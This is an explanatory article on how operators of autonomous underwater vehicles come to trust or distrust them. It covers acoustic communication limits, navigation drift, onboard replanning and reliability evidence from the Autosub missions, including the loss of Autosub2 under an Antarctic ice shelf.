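# Operators' trust in autonomous underwater vehicles

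## Underwater vehicles, their operators and what calibrated trust means

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed, untethered submersible that carries out a mission without continuous human control. Scientists, companies and navies use AUVs to map the seabed, photograph reefs, measure the water and look for mines. The University of Washington built one of the first in 1957. Operators typically load a plan before launch, and the vehicle follows it for hours or days, out of sight and often out of contact.

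People still have to judge whether the plan is safe, whether to leave the vehicle alone or call it up early, and whether to believe the data it brings back. "Operator" here is a broad term for anyone who plans, launches, supervises or commands a vehicle, or decides whether to use its data.

### The vehicles and their users

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is connected to a ship by a cable that carries power down and video up, and a pilot on the ship steers it live. *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Canadian military, describes how the cable drags and snags, and how the pilot has to manage it while steering the vehicle. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable or pilot. Its operators, who may be on a ship or ashore, tell it in advance where to go and what to do there.

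*Marine Sampling Field Manual for AUVs (Autonomous Underwater Vehicles)* (Monk, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) divides propeller-driven AUVs into cruising vehicles, which are torpedo-shaped and suited to long straight tracks, and hovering vehicles, which have several propellers and can work slowly over steep reefs. Gliders are AUVs that move forward without a propeller. A pump changes the glider's buoyancy so that it alternately sinks and rises, and its wings convert some of that movement into forward travel. This is slow but takes very little power, so a glider can stay out for weeks or months. Navies usually say unmanned undersea vehicle (UUV) instead of AUV, though some authors, including Ho and colleagues, also use UUV for ROVs.

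Ocean scientists use AUVs for surveys that would otherwise occupy a ship or a pilot. Oil and gas companies use them to map the seabed before laying pipelines, and this use is established enough that the International Marine Contractors Association has issued guidance on auditing the vehicles, as Offshore reported in *IMCA issues guidance for AUV users* (2021). Navies have used them mainly to find mines. In August 2026, US officials said that underwater drones had scanned the main shipping lane on the Omani side of the Strait of Hormuz and found more than 100 suspicious objects.

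### One survey, from plan to map

Sentry is a research AUV about three metres long that can dive to 6,000 metres. The National Deep Submergence Facility's *AUV Sentry Users Guide* (2018) sets out who decides what on a cruise, so readers can use it to trace who is responsible at each stage of a seabed survey.

Planning starts with the chief scientist, who leads the research party and knows what the map is for. Sentry usually has a staff of five on board, and one of them, the mission planner, turns that purpose into tracks, heights and speeds. The planner has to balance the area covered against the detail of the map. Sentry's multibeam sonar uses a fan of sound beams to measure depth across a wide strip of seabed. When Sentry is 60 to 80 metres above the bottom, the sonar covers roughly 0.6 square kilometres an hour and measures a depth every 1 to 1.5 metres. At 20 metres, it measures a depth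 every 0.3 to 0.5 metres, but coverage drops by about three quarters. The planner must also judge the terrain, since a cliff as tall as the vehicle's height above the bottom is a hazard. Monk and colleagues tell survey teams never to send an AUV over seabed that nobody has mapped.

Before launch, the engineers test the vehicle on deck. The expedition leader (the head of the Sentry team), the ship's captain and the chief scientist can then decide together whether to dive, based on the forecast and the state of the sea. If the expedition leader judges the dive unsafe, that judgment is final, and nobody ashore may question it.

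The ship tracks Sentry to the bottom and through the first 10 to 30 minutes of the mission. The expedition leader then decides whether the ship stays close and supplies position fixes or leaves to do other work. The team prefers either to remain within 6 to 8 kilometres or to check on the vehicle at least every six hours, partly because Sentry might otherwise abort its mission and surface without anyone knowing. At a check, the operators can let the dive continue, move the survey to a different area, or end the dive. The expedition leader can also cancel a dive for bad weather, even when nothing is wrong with the vehicle.

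To recover Sentry, the ship must be back in tracking range two to three hours before the vehicle is due at the surface, and the expedition leader sets the exact time. Someone on deck then usually drives the vehicle to the ship by radio. If an AUV gets stuck, Monk and colleagues advise operators to log its last known position, send an abort code and, if it still does not move, send an ROV after it.

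The acoustic link (communication by sound through water) carries too little data to combine all the position records during the dive, so the ship and the vehicle each keep their own estimate. Staff merge these after the dive to work out properly where the vehicle has been. A data processor turns the sonar records into maps, which the National Deep Submergence Facility says requires significant judgement and experience. The scientists then decide whether to use the result, discard part of it or ask for another dive.

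That last decision is more dangerous in a mine hunt. Ho and colleagues describe a sonar operator who searches the AUV's images of the seabed for anything that resembles a mine, which a diver then inspects. The sonar operator may never have handled the vehicle. If the AUV missed a strip of seabed and nobody noticed, ships may later sail over any mines there.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

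An ROV pilot can watch a mistake happen and correct it. An AUV's operators mostly cannot, and this is where trust comes in. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later research builds on, argue that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. They define it as a person's attitude that some agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when things are uncertain and they are vulnerable. For an AUV operator that amounts to a willingness to depend on the vehicle when the outcome is uncertain and matters. (Strictly, Lee and See treat willingness as an intention, which grows out of the attitude. The line that matters more in practice is the one between both of these and behaviour.)

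A vehicle's trustworthiness is how well it does the task in the given conditions, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Reliance is what the operator does, such as letting a dive continue, accepting a map or intervening.

Lee and See warn against inferring trust directly from reliance. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. Reliance therefore also depends on workload, lack of time and operators' confidence in their own skill. An expedition leader who leaves Sentry on the bottom because the sea is too rough for a recovery is relying on it, but may not trust it much. Researchers therefore also have to ask operators about their trust, usually with questionnaires.

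Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does and has done, such as its record of completed dives. *Process* is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. An operator who has seen a cruising AUV finish thirty surveys over flat mud has good evidence of its performance, but knowing its purpose should make the same operator wary of sending it to photograph a reef wall.

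### Too much trust and too little

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), supplied the standard names for two ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Both terms describe behaviour, and the corresponding attitudes are overtrust and undertrust, which mean trusting a vehicle more or less than its performance warrants.

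A team might overtrust a hovering AUV after twenty good dives in a row. When it comes back from a reef on time with a full disk, they copy the files without checking them and sail for the next site. A week later, an analyst finds that the position log stopped halfway through the dive, and nobody can say where half the photographs were taken. Monk and colleagues list this fault among those to look for as soon as the data are off the vehicle, along with a dead camera and black images from a strobe that fires out of step with the shutter. The punctual return was decent evidence that the propellers and batteries had worked, but very little evidence that the log had. The classic real case at sea involves a crewed ship, the cruise liner *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew went on trusting it for a day or more while the ship drifted off course and finally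 ran aground.

Undertrust might lead a supervisor to end a dive unnecessarily. Suppose a vehicle like Sentry is 12 hours into a 26-hour mapping dive when two expected status messages fail to arrive. The vehicle is fine and the water has blocked the sound, but the supervisor assumes it is in trouble and still orders it to surface once contact returns. At Sentry's usual rate, the 14 lost hours would leave about 8 square kilometres of seabed unmapped, and a full recharge and turnaround can take another 16 hours.

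Nobody seems to know how often this happens. Ho and colleagues write that operators commonly have low trust in an AUV to finish its mission, but they drew this from existing literature and say that few data exist on the size of such problems. Their search found only two articles directly about the human side of operating underwater vehicles.

They do report one case of disuse, in software that searches sonar images for mines. Sonar operators regard it as more of a burden than an aid because it raises so many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the target is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 mines lie among 10,000 objects on the seabed, and the software flags 90 per cent of the mines but also 5 per cent of everything else. It will flag 9 mines and about 500 harmless objects, so fewer than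 2 alarms in 100 are real. An operator is right to doubt each alarm. Ignoring the software altogether is a mistake only if the operator would find more mines with it than without it.

### Why the aim is calibrated trust

Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with a vehicle's trustworthiness across tasks and conditions, is a better aim than simply more trust. Developers who want people to adopt their vehicles hope to raise trust, and Ho and colleagues describe some of the interface work on AUVs as having that goal. But raising trust helps only operators who trust too little. It makes matters worse for those who already trust too much, and it doesn't make the vehicle more trustworthy.

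Lee and See picture calibration as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, points above it are overtrust, and points below it are what they call distrust. They also define *resolution* as how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator who trusts an excellent vehicle and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution, even if the average level of trust is about right. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole.

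Sentry's navigation shows why no single level of trust in the vehicle can be right for all conditions. Between outside fixes, Sentry works out its position from its measured speed and heading, with a typical error of 0.1 per cent of the distance travelled. That is very good, but over 26 hours at 0.9 metres a second the error could put the last survey lines some 80 metres out, on a map that shows detail of about a metre. The method is less accurate over bare volcanic rock and very steep ground, and it hardly works more than 200 metres above the bottom.

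General suspicion of automation is not a safe default. Lee and See cite a laboratory study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

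Even with calibrated trust, an operator has to weigh the stakes when deciding what to do. Suppose that recalling a silent vehicle early wastes $50,000 of ship time, losing it would cost $2.5 million, and an early recall would certainly save it if it were in trouble. Recall then makes sense whenever the chance of trouble is above 2 per cent. An operator who correctly puts that chance at 3 per cent should recall the vehicle, even though there will usually be nothing wrong with it. The supervisor in the earlier example therefore undertrusted the vehicle only if the supervisor overestimated how strongly two missing messages indicated trouble.

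### Mental models and situation awareness

To judge what a missing message means, an operator needs a mental model of the vehicle, which is an understanding of what it can do, how it works and why it acts as it does. An operator with a good mental model knows that silence is normal when the ship is far away and more worrying when the ship is close overhead.

The operator also needs to know how this particular dive is going, which is usually called situation awareness. The usual account, from Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), distinguishes three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A Sentry mapping dive, for example, normally uses 3.4 per cent of the battery per hour. If a status message ten hours in shows that 45 per cent has gone, the first level is reading that number correctly.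 The second is recognising that it should be about 34 per cent and that something, perhaps a current, is making the vehicle use extra power. The third is working out that a charge meant to last 26 hours will now last about 20, and that the final survey lines will not get done unless someone changes the plan.

Attention and working memory limit how much of this anyone can do, and in Endsley's theory mental models help people overcome those limits. In the battery example, the message supplied one number, and the operator drew on existing knowledge of the vehicle for the normal rate of use, the likely cause and the forecast.

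## How weak communication, hidden decisions and late feedback distort trust

AUV operators often lack even the one number in the battery example, and some cannot know what a normal dive looks like because the vehicle's software changes the plan during the dive. In 2011, Ho and colleagues reported low trust in AUVs and attributed it to a lack of information. Water carries wireless signals badly, so operators seldom know where an AUV is or whether it is working properly, and they have no guarantee that it did what they programmed it to do.

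The physical limits on underwater communication are well established, but their effect on operators' trust is mostly inferred. Low trust is only one possible result, since an operator who doesn't learn of a fault may keep trusting a vehicle that is no longer reliable.

### Why so little gets through the water

Radio connects aerial drones and spacecraft to their operators, but it barely penetrates seawater, which absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity well (typically 4 siemens per metre, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026)). *Low-Complexity RSS-based Underwater Localization with Unknown Transmit Power* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at up to 1,000 decibels per metre for a Wi-Fi signal and about 100 for a much lower-frequency signal at 10 megahertz. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold loss of power, so even the lower-frequency signal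 has only about one ten-billionth of its power left after a metre. Extremely low frequencies do reach submarines, but they need very large antennas and carry only tens of bits per second, almost always one way, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026).

Light can carry more data over short distances. Experimenters have sent 10 gigabits per second through about 30 metres of coastal water. But Li and colleagues cite a test in cloudy water that lost 32 per cent of its data packets over 7.5 metres, at a far lower data rate. They put the usual limit at about 100 metres, which is too short to link a ship to a vehicle 3 kilometres away.

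The remaining option is sound, which seawater absorbs at only about 1 decibel per kilometre at 9 kilohertz. The formula that Li and colleagues use gives about 8 decibels per kilometre at 30 kilohertz and 34 at 100 kilohertz, so high frequencies fade quickly. Low frequencies travel far but leave only a narrow band for signalling. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) reports that acoustic links therefore carry tens to hundreds of bits per second over tens of kilometres or more, kilobits per second over a few kilometres, and hundreds of kilobits per second over at most a few hundred metres.

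Acoustic modems, which turn data into sound and back, vary a good deal in speed within these limits. Durrant, Meyers and colleagues (2025), in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, built a fleet of small AUVs whose modems send 30 bytes every 4 seconds. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) ran at 100 bits per second. *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) lists 1,000 bits per second for a field-tested unit with a stable range of 5.5 kilometres. Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, used the fastest of the four, which could send up to 13,900 bits per second with its maximum range set to 3.5 kilometres. The times below come from simple division and ignore lost packets and pauses between transmissions.

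| Modem | Bits per second | 28-byte status message | One-megabyte image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AUV fleet (2025) | 60 | 4 seconds | 37 hours |
| Network experiments (2026) | 100 | 2 seconds | 22 hours |
| Field-tested unit (2026) | 1,000 | 0.2 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Loch trials (2018), top rate | 13,900 | 0.02 seconds | 10 minutes |

Pictures would be slow to send even when compressed. *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey*, by Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues, cites a case in which one colour image of about a million pixels took 15 minutes to arrive in real conditions, with many packets lost.

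Acoustic messages also take time to arrive. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so an operator waits at least 4 seconds for a reply from a vehicle 3 kilometres away. This delay rules out steering by joystick but hardly affects supervision, since an AUV moving at 1.5 metres per second covers only 6 metres in 4 seconds. The low data rate and lost messages hinder supervision more than the delay does.

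In Durrant and colleagues' fleet, each status message holds the vehicle's estimated position, its depth and a few yes-or-no status flags. The operator can follow the vehicle on a map but cannot tell from these messages whether its photographs are sharp or black. The only acoustic command the operator could so far send was to abort the mission, so an operator with mild doubts had to either let the mission continue or end it.

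Silence is harder still to interpret. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a vehicle has just run into trouble that would stop it transmitting, and two expected messages then fail to arrive. If the link usually loses 30 per cent of messages, two in a row will go missing from a healthy vehicle 9 per cent of the time, so the chance of trouble is still only about 1 per cent. If the link usually loses 5 per cent, the same silence raises the chance to about 29 per cent. At the costs assumed earlier, recall makes sense above a 2 per cent chance of trouble, so the operator should recall the vehicle only in the second case. These figures assume that each message is lost independently. In practice, one bad patch of water can block several in a row, so silence is usually weaker evidence of trouble than the figures suggest.

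The operator has to understand the acoustic link as well as the vehicle, and the link keeps changing. Sound reaches the receiver by several paths after bouncing off the surface and the seabed, and a sharp change in water density can block the signal. During a 2022 dive described by Lindzey and colleagues, the ship had to wait to one side of the survey site, at a distance of about one and a half times the water depth. The sonar map it received was too poor to use until the vehicle moved closer to the ship.

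### Why the position on the screen may be wrong

Satellite positioning depends on radio, so an AUV loses it when it dives. It then navigates by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its speed and heading as Sentry does between fixes, and small errors in either build up. Zhou, Gezer and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* that with only motion sensors and a speed estimated from the thrusters, the estimated position can drift by up to several kilometres an hour. Most modern AUVs therefore carry a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed over the ground by bouncing sound off the seabed. Zhou and colleagues say this can cut the drift to about 5 per cent or less.

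If a vehicle's estimated position drifts by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, it will be about 54 metres out after two hours at 1.5 metres per second, or 10.8 kilometres. At 5 per cent the error would be 540 metres, and at Sentry's typical 0.1 per cent about 11 metres. An error of 54 metres hardly matters on a map of water temperature across a bay, but in a mine hunt it could send a diver to an empty patch of seabed.

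The Doppler log works only within range of the seabed, and it can fail over a soft bottom. In mid-water, an unmeasured current of 0.2 metres per second would carry the vehicle 1.4 kilometres off course in two hours. Zhou and colleagues cite methods that estimate speed from a model of the vehicle instead. These drift by about 75 to 100 metres an hour, and the simpler one does not account for the current.

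A tidy track on the screen is poor evidence of good navigation. The vehicle steers by its own estimate of its position, so the reported track can follow the planned lines while the real one wanders. An operator who judges by the reported track will trust the navigation too much. If the ship also tracks the vehicle by sound, the operator sees a second position that differs from the first and may not know which to believe. Trust can then fall too low, because staff usually reconstruct the track after the dive and the finished map may still be good.

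Lindzey and colleagues ran into the problem while looking for a sunken car with a hybrid vehicle that can work as an AUV or an ROV. The sonar map showed a promising bump, so the operators sent the vehicle over it with a camera. They then asked for the photograph from the moment they expected the vehicle to be above the car. It showed only a hint of something in one corner, and they had to step back through earlier images to find the car. The operators were experts and corrected for drift by hand. A less experienced team could easily have decided that the bump was a false alarm.

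*Towards arctic AUV navigation* (2018) points out that a vehicle under ice cannot limit drift by surfacing regularly for a new satellite fix, as it can in open water.

### When a correct decision looks like a fault

Surfacing for a position fix can alarm an operator who does not expect it. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes an AUV that finishes surveying one area and sets off for the next. On the way, its software brings it up for a satellite fix, and it then resumes the journey. Nothing is wrong, but an operator who sees only that the vehicle has left its route and is rising could think it has aborted its mission. Even an experienced operator, who can think of several reasons for the manoeuvre, may have no way to tell which is correct.

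The paper argues that planners cannot foresee everything that might happen on a complex mission, so the vehicle behaves in ways operators do not expect. It argues that this lowers their trust and leads them to interrupt missions unnecessarily. Johnson, Patrón and Lane call this kind of shortfall a trust deficit. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect on trust.

Onboard replanning, in which software changes the mission under water, widens the gap. Robb and colleagues describe Neptune, a system from the Edinburgh company SeeByte. Its operators specify objectives, such as areas to survey. Before launch, the software displays a rehearsal track for each vehicle. During the mission, the software may carry out the objectives differently from the rehearsal to suit the currents and the vehicles' capabilities. Robb and colleagues say this can leave operators unsure whether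 a mission is going to plan.

Suppose the rehearsal sends one vehicle north and another south, but a strong current then makes it more efficient to swap their directions. Fifteen minutes after launch, the chart shows both vehicles going the opposite way from the rehearsal. The operator can't tell from the chart whether the software changed the plan to save battery power or the waypoints were swapped by mistake. Aborting the mission would override a good decision. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because an operator who has watched the software take ten sensible detours may assume that a vehicle with a jammed fin is taking another.

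Faster modems alone would not solve this. A vehicle can send a reason such as "surfacing for a fix" in a single byte if its designers have listed the possible reasons in advance, and Durrant and colleagues' status message leaves two bytes unused. Explaining the vehicle's behaviour is harder when it depends on software that has learned from examples and has no such list. A SeeByte article in Hydro International (2020) acknowledges that it is difficult to know where and why learned perception will fail, and links operators' trust directly to predictability and explainability. SeeByte sells autonomy software, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

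The weak communication link makes the vehicle's opaque decisions even harder to check. Image classifiers become less reliable as water clarity, lighting and the vehicle's height change, and Thornton (2024) notes that their outputs are hard to trust without pictures to check them against. The link can easily carry the word "coral", but sending enough photographs to check it would take far longer.

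Doubts of this kind also help to keep replanning software off vehicles altogether. In *Adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles*, Brito, Lewis and colleagues consulted 25 experts, including AUV developers, on why such software had not moved from research into ordinary use. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that the most probable cause was uncertainty about how the vehicle would respond, at 39.7 per cent. At a second level of causes, too few demonstration trials accounted for 26.1 per cent and a lack of risk assessment for 13.5 per cent. These figures reflect expert opinion about adoption and do not show how operators behave during a mission.

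### Why experience corrects trust so slowly

Operators could correct most of these mistakes if they soon saw how each decision turned out, but on a typical deep-sea dive the data products become available only after recovery. Kaeli (2017), in *Do AUVs Dream of Electric Eels?*, describes trust as part of a loop. An AUV's software attaches no meaning to the data it collects. As people supply more meaning, for instance by labelling one kind of image "rocky" and another "sandy", they can come to trust the vehicle more. The low-bandwidth link slows this loop and, Kaeli adds, the development of the vehicles.

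This is an engineer's argument from experience, and no published experiment seems to have varied how long AUV operators wait for results and then measured their trust. But operators do seem to have few results to learn from. A 26-hour Sentry dive with a 16-hour turnaround takes 42 hours, which allows at most 12 dives in three weeks. An ROV pilot sees the effects of more than 12 commands in a few minutes. Even 12 successful dives in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a vehicle that failed on one dive in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of completing them all.

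The results also arrive all at once. By the time operators see a distorted strip on a map, they may have made dozens of judgements about late messages, currents and battery use, and they have to work out which judgement was wrong.

Undertrust and overtrust can both hide the evidence that would correct them. When a supervisor recalls a vehicle early, nobody finds out whether it would have finished the survey. If a team accepts a faulty map without checking it, the fault may go unnoticed until someone relies on the map for something important.

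Late feedback can still be detailed. The vehicle's logs may cover the whole dive, and a team that reads them can learn whether a silent vehicle was working properly all along, or why it changed course. Reading the logs takes time between dives, when the same people may be busy preparing for the next launch.

### What has changed since 2011

Ho and colleagues described AUVs that could not change their own programme, avoid unforeseen obstacles or navigate precisely. Some sent their position late and unreliably, while others sent only a "heartbeat", a signal that the vehicle was still running. Their report puts the delay at up to five times that of communication at the surface. That figure is doubtful because radio travels about 200,000 times faster than sound in water, and it may be a slip for five orders of magnitude.

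Acoustic links were expected to improve, and operators can now do more with them. In Robb and colleagues' trials in a Scottish sea loch, an operator ashore typed questions about a live survey while a robot boat relayed messages between the acoustic link and Wi-Fi. By 2022, Lindzey and colleagues were receiving maps and photographs during a dive. Some vehicles have also become cheap. Durrant and colleagues' basic design costs less than $3,000, so losing one matters much less than losing a vehicle worth millions, and operators need less trust to launch it.

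Replanning has advanced more slowly. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) classes map displays, waypoint navigation and fault monitoring as established industrial functions, but still places adaptive and learned autonomy at the research stage. The review mainly covers remotely operated machines, so it is only a rough guide to AUVs. It does suggest that most operators today know too little about a fairly simple vehicle, much as they did in 2011. If replanning spreads, they will have to judge a more complicated vehicle over a link that is still slow.

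### Whether AUVs are a special case

A sceptic could reply that other machines have the same problems, and delay is certainly not unique to the sea. Sound crosses 3 kilometres of water in 2 seconds, whereas a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and people have operated rovers there for years.

A rover's radio link may be slow, but it carries photographs good enough for planning the next drive, and the rover can stand still until instructions come. A cruising AUV cannot wait in this way. Durrant and colleagues report that their vehicles' fins control heading and pitch only when the vehicle is moving forward, and AUVs typically float upwards if they lose power. For spacecraft near the Earth, even the delay is short, with commercial links through low-orbit satellites taking 25 to 70 milliseconds.

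Each of these problems also occurs in other machines; learned software, for example, is hard to explain in cars too. AUV developers can therefore learn something about each problem individually from research on those machines. That research is a weaker guide to operators who face all the problems at once and have few chances to learn from the outcome.

The other objection, that many AUVs follow fixed and predictable routes, is stronger. Brito and colleagues themselves say that AUVs tend to operate "in an automatic rather than autonomous way", and Lindzey and colleagues say that a dive typically follows a planned track. On such a dive, an operator with the plan and a clock knows roughly where the vehicle should be, and a large departure from the route is real evidence of trouble. Opacity then matters little, though drift and late feedback are still problems.

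Weak communication, hidden decisions and late feedback do not affect trust in all AUVs equally. They matter little for a small vehicle that spends an hour on a fixed route in a lake, close to its boat, because the operator can copy the data and repeat the run the same day. Gliders stay at sea for months, but they can report by satellite whenever they surface, which makes them easier to follow. The problems are greater on a day-long mapping dive in deep water, where messages are sparse and results are slow to come, even though the route is fixed. They are greatest for a vehicle that replans its own mission and cannot surface for days, as on a long journey under ice. Mine hunting can also be one of the harder cases, even on a short, fixed route, because the operator may get no sign that the vehicle has missed a mine.

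## Establishing how reliable the vehicle is

Operators can match their trust to an AUV's performance only if they know how well it performs, and there is usually little evidence of this. A research team may own only one vehicle, its missions take hours or days, and losses in open water are so rare that the team may never have had one. Operators still ask for proof before they give the vehicle a task, so engineers have had to work out how much they can conclude from a limited record.

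A reliable AUV might be one that returns, completes its missions without a fault, or collects accurate data. Published estimates mostly concern faults and losses. A vehicle that always returns can still miss mines, so its detection accuracy needs to be tested separately.

### What a fault log shows

Much of the published work concerns Autosub, a series of large research AUVs from Southampton. Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001) reviewed the log sheets of 240 missions between 1996 and 2000 in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*. The vehicle covered 2,994 kilometres, developed 64 faults and always came back. Human error was the most common of 13 kinds of fault, and failures rarely involved the vehicle's autonomy, so operators had more reason to worry about the pre-launch checklist than about the vehicle's decisions under water.

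The vehicle averaged 0.27 faults per mission overall, but the rate varied widely over time. It fell from 0.50 in late 1997 to 0.13 in the second half of 1999, as the team gained experience, repaired old faults and improved its procedures. It rose to 0.58 in 2000, partly because a new system for releasing a recovery float caused faults. On each of the last two missions the vehicle hit the seabed while following the terrain, and on the final one it was wedged under an overhang until an ROV freed it.

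Comparisons of reliability also depend on whether faults are counted per mission or per kilometre. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths (2009) give 1.60 faults per mission for Autosub3 and 0.23 for its predecessor, a sevenfold difference. The rates per kilometre were much closer, at 0.031 and 0.024, because Autosub3's missions averaged 52 kilometres and its predecessor's about 10. Most of Autosub3's campaigns were also severe tests meant to improve its reliability.

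### From faults to the chance of finishing

A mission planner needs to know how likely the vehicle is to complete a mission of a given length. Planners can estimate this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after treatment. The method also uses data from missions without faults. If a vehicle completes a 30-kilometre mission without a fault, the distance to its next fault is more than 30 kilometres, and statisticians call such a record "censored".

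Griffiths and colleagues fitted a standard curve, the Weibull distribution, to the distances. It gives the chance of travelling *x* kilometres without a fault as

R(x) = exp[−(x/α)^β]

Here α is the distance by which 63 per cent of missions would have developed a fault, and β describes how the risk changes with distance. For all 240 missions, α was 404 kilometres and β was 0.678. A β below 1 means the risk per kilometre falls as the mission goes on. On a 150-kilometre mission, the chance of a fault is 40 per cent at launch, but if the vehicle completes the first 10 kilometres without a fault, the chance of one in the remaining 140 is 35 per cent. This is a good reason for a ship to track an AUV at the start of a dive, provided that the crew receive enough information to recognise a fault and can still recall the vehicle.

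Most faults don't lead to the loss of a vehicle, because in open water it can usually float to the surface, where the ship can recover it. To estimate the risk under ice, Griffiths and colleagues asked which of the 240 missions would have ended in a loss if the ocean had had a "rigid lid". They picked seven, or 2.9 per cent. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1 to 6 per cent, and they acknowledge that choosing the seven was a matter of judgement.

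They then left out the two seabed collisions, since the next campaign would stay in mid-water, and calculated a 64 per cent chance that Autosub would survive ten missions in Antarctica's Weddell Sea in 2001, including 275 kilometres under ice. It survived, although it hit the side of an iceberg on one mission. A single success barely tests the forecast, because survival would also have been unsurprising if the true chance had been 40 or 90 per cent.

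### What a clean record can prove

The risk of loss may not be negligible even for a team that has never lost a vehicle. If the team has completed 100 comparable, independent missions without a loss, the loss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent per mission, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit comes from the chance of 100 safe returns, which is (1 − p)^100 if the chance of loss on each mission is *p*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of 0.0295. At any higher loss rate, 100 missions in a row without a loss would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

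At that rate, the chance of completing the next 20 missions without losing a vehicle is 0.9705^20, or 55 per cent, so the chance of losing at least one is 45 per cent.

The highest loss rate reasonably consistent with the record is 3 per cent, and the best estimate is lower. Someone who initially considered every loss rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would now expect a rate of about 1 per cent, and a 17 per cent chance of at least one loss in 20 missions. An owner who can afford to lose the vehicle might plan on those figures. If a loss would end a research programme, the 45 per cent chance of at least one loss in 20 missions, based on the 3 per cent rate, deserves more attention.

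A short record without losses is much weaker evidence of reliability than a long one. After 12 dives without a loss, the loss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. A team would need 299 missions without a loss to bring that limit down to 1 per cent.

The missions must also be comparable and independent, which real missions seldom are. Autosub's 240 safe returns would put the limit at 1.2 per cent. But the first 55 missions averaged 620 metres, and the vehicle ran as an ROV on many of them, so they provide little evidence about long dives. The limit also applies only to waters like those in the record. Griffiths and colleagues estimated a figure more than twice as high for the same missions under overhead cover.

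### The loss of Autosub2

In February 2005 a team took Autosub2 to the Fimbulisen, a floating ice shelf in Antarctica. The vehicle completed one mission under the shelf but became trapped on the next, mission 383. It was beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the open sea, according to Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* says the vehicle's beacon gave its exact position, but nobody could reach it.

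Autosub2's engineers had known that such a loss was quite possible. The rigid-lid estimate was four years old by then, and Griffiths and colleagues had published it with Autosub's coming ice-shelf missions in mind. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) criticised how the organisation used such knowledge. It found that the designers had followed sound engineering practice but had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk when they made decisions, and it called this a major management weakness.

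The inquiry attributed the loss of Autosub to a technical failure on the vehicle but never established which one. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. An abort made Autosub drop a weight and float up, which helps recovery in open water but traps the vehicle against the underside of an ice shelf. The hardware and stored logs that could have settled the question were lost with the vehicle.

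The inquiry assigned a 52 per cent probability to the fault originating in manufacture and assembly, 25 per cent to maintenance, 14 per cent to design, 7 per cent to operations and 1 per cent to outside factors. These percentages express a panel's beliefs about a single event, but they were useful because they directed attention to electrical connectors, wiring and quality control. The inquiry also recommended a reliability analysis before future Autosub campaigns and a risk management strategy suited to the team.

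### Asking experts when there is too little to count

Griffiths and Trembanis call the risk of losing an AUV a "trans-scientific" problem, one that people can state in scientific terms but cannot solve by science alone. No team will send a vehicle under an ice shelf hundreds of times to measure how often it is lost. Instead, people with long experience of AUVs can go through the team's list of the vehicle's faults and judge what each would have led to in another environment.

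*Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) describes how eight experts assessed 63 faults and incidents from Autosub3's history. For each one, the experts gave the probability that it would cause a loss in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf, making about 2,000 judgements in total. Brito and Griffiths list each expert's mean, and the last column below averages those means.

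| Environment | Lowest expert's mean | Highest expert's mean | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 28% | 11% |
| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 39% | 26% |

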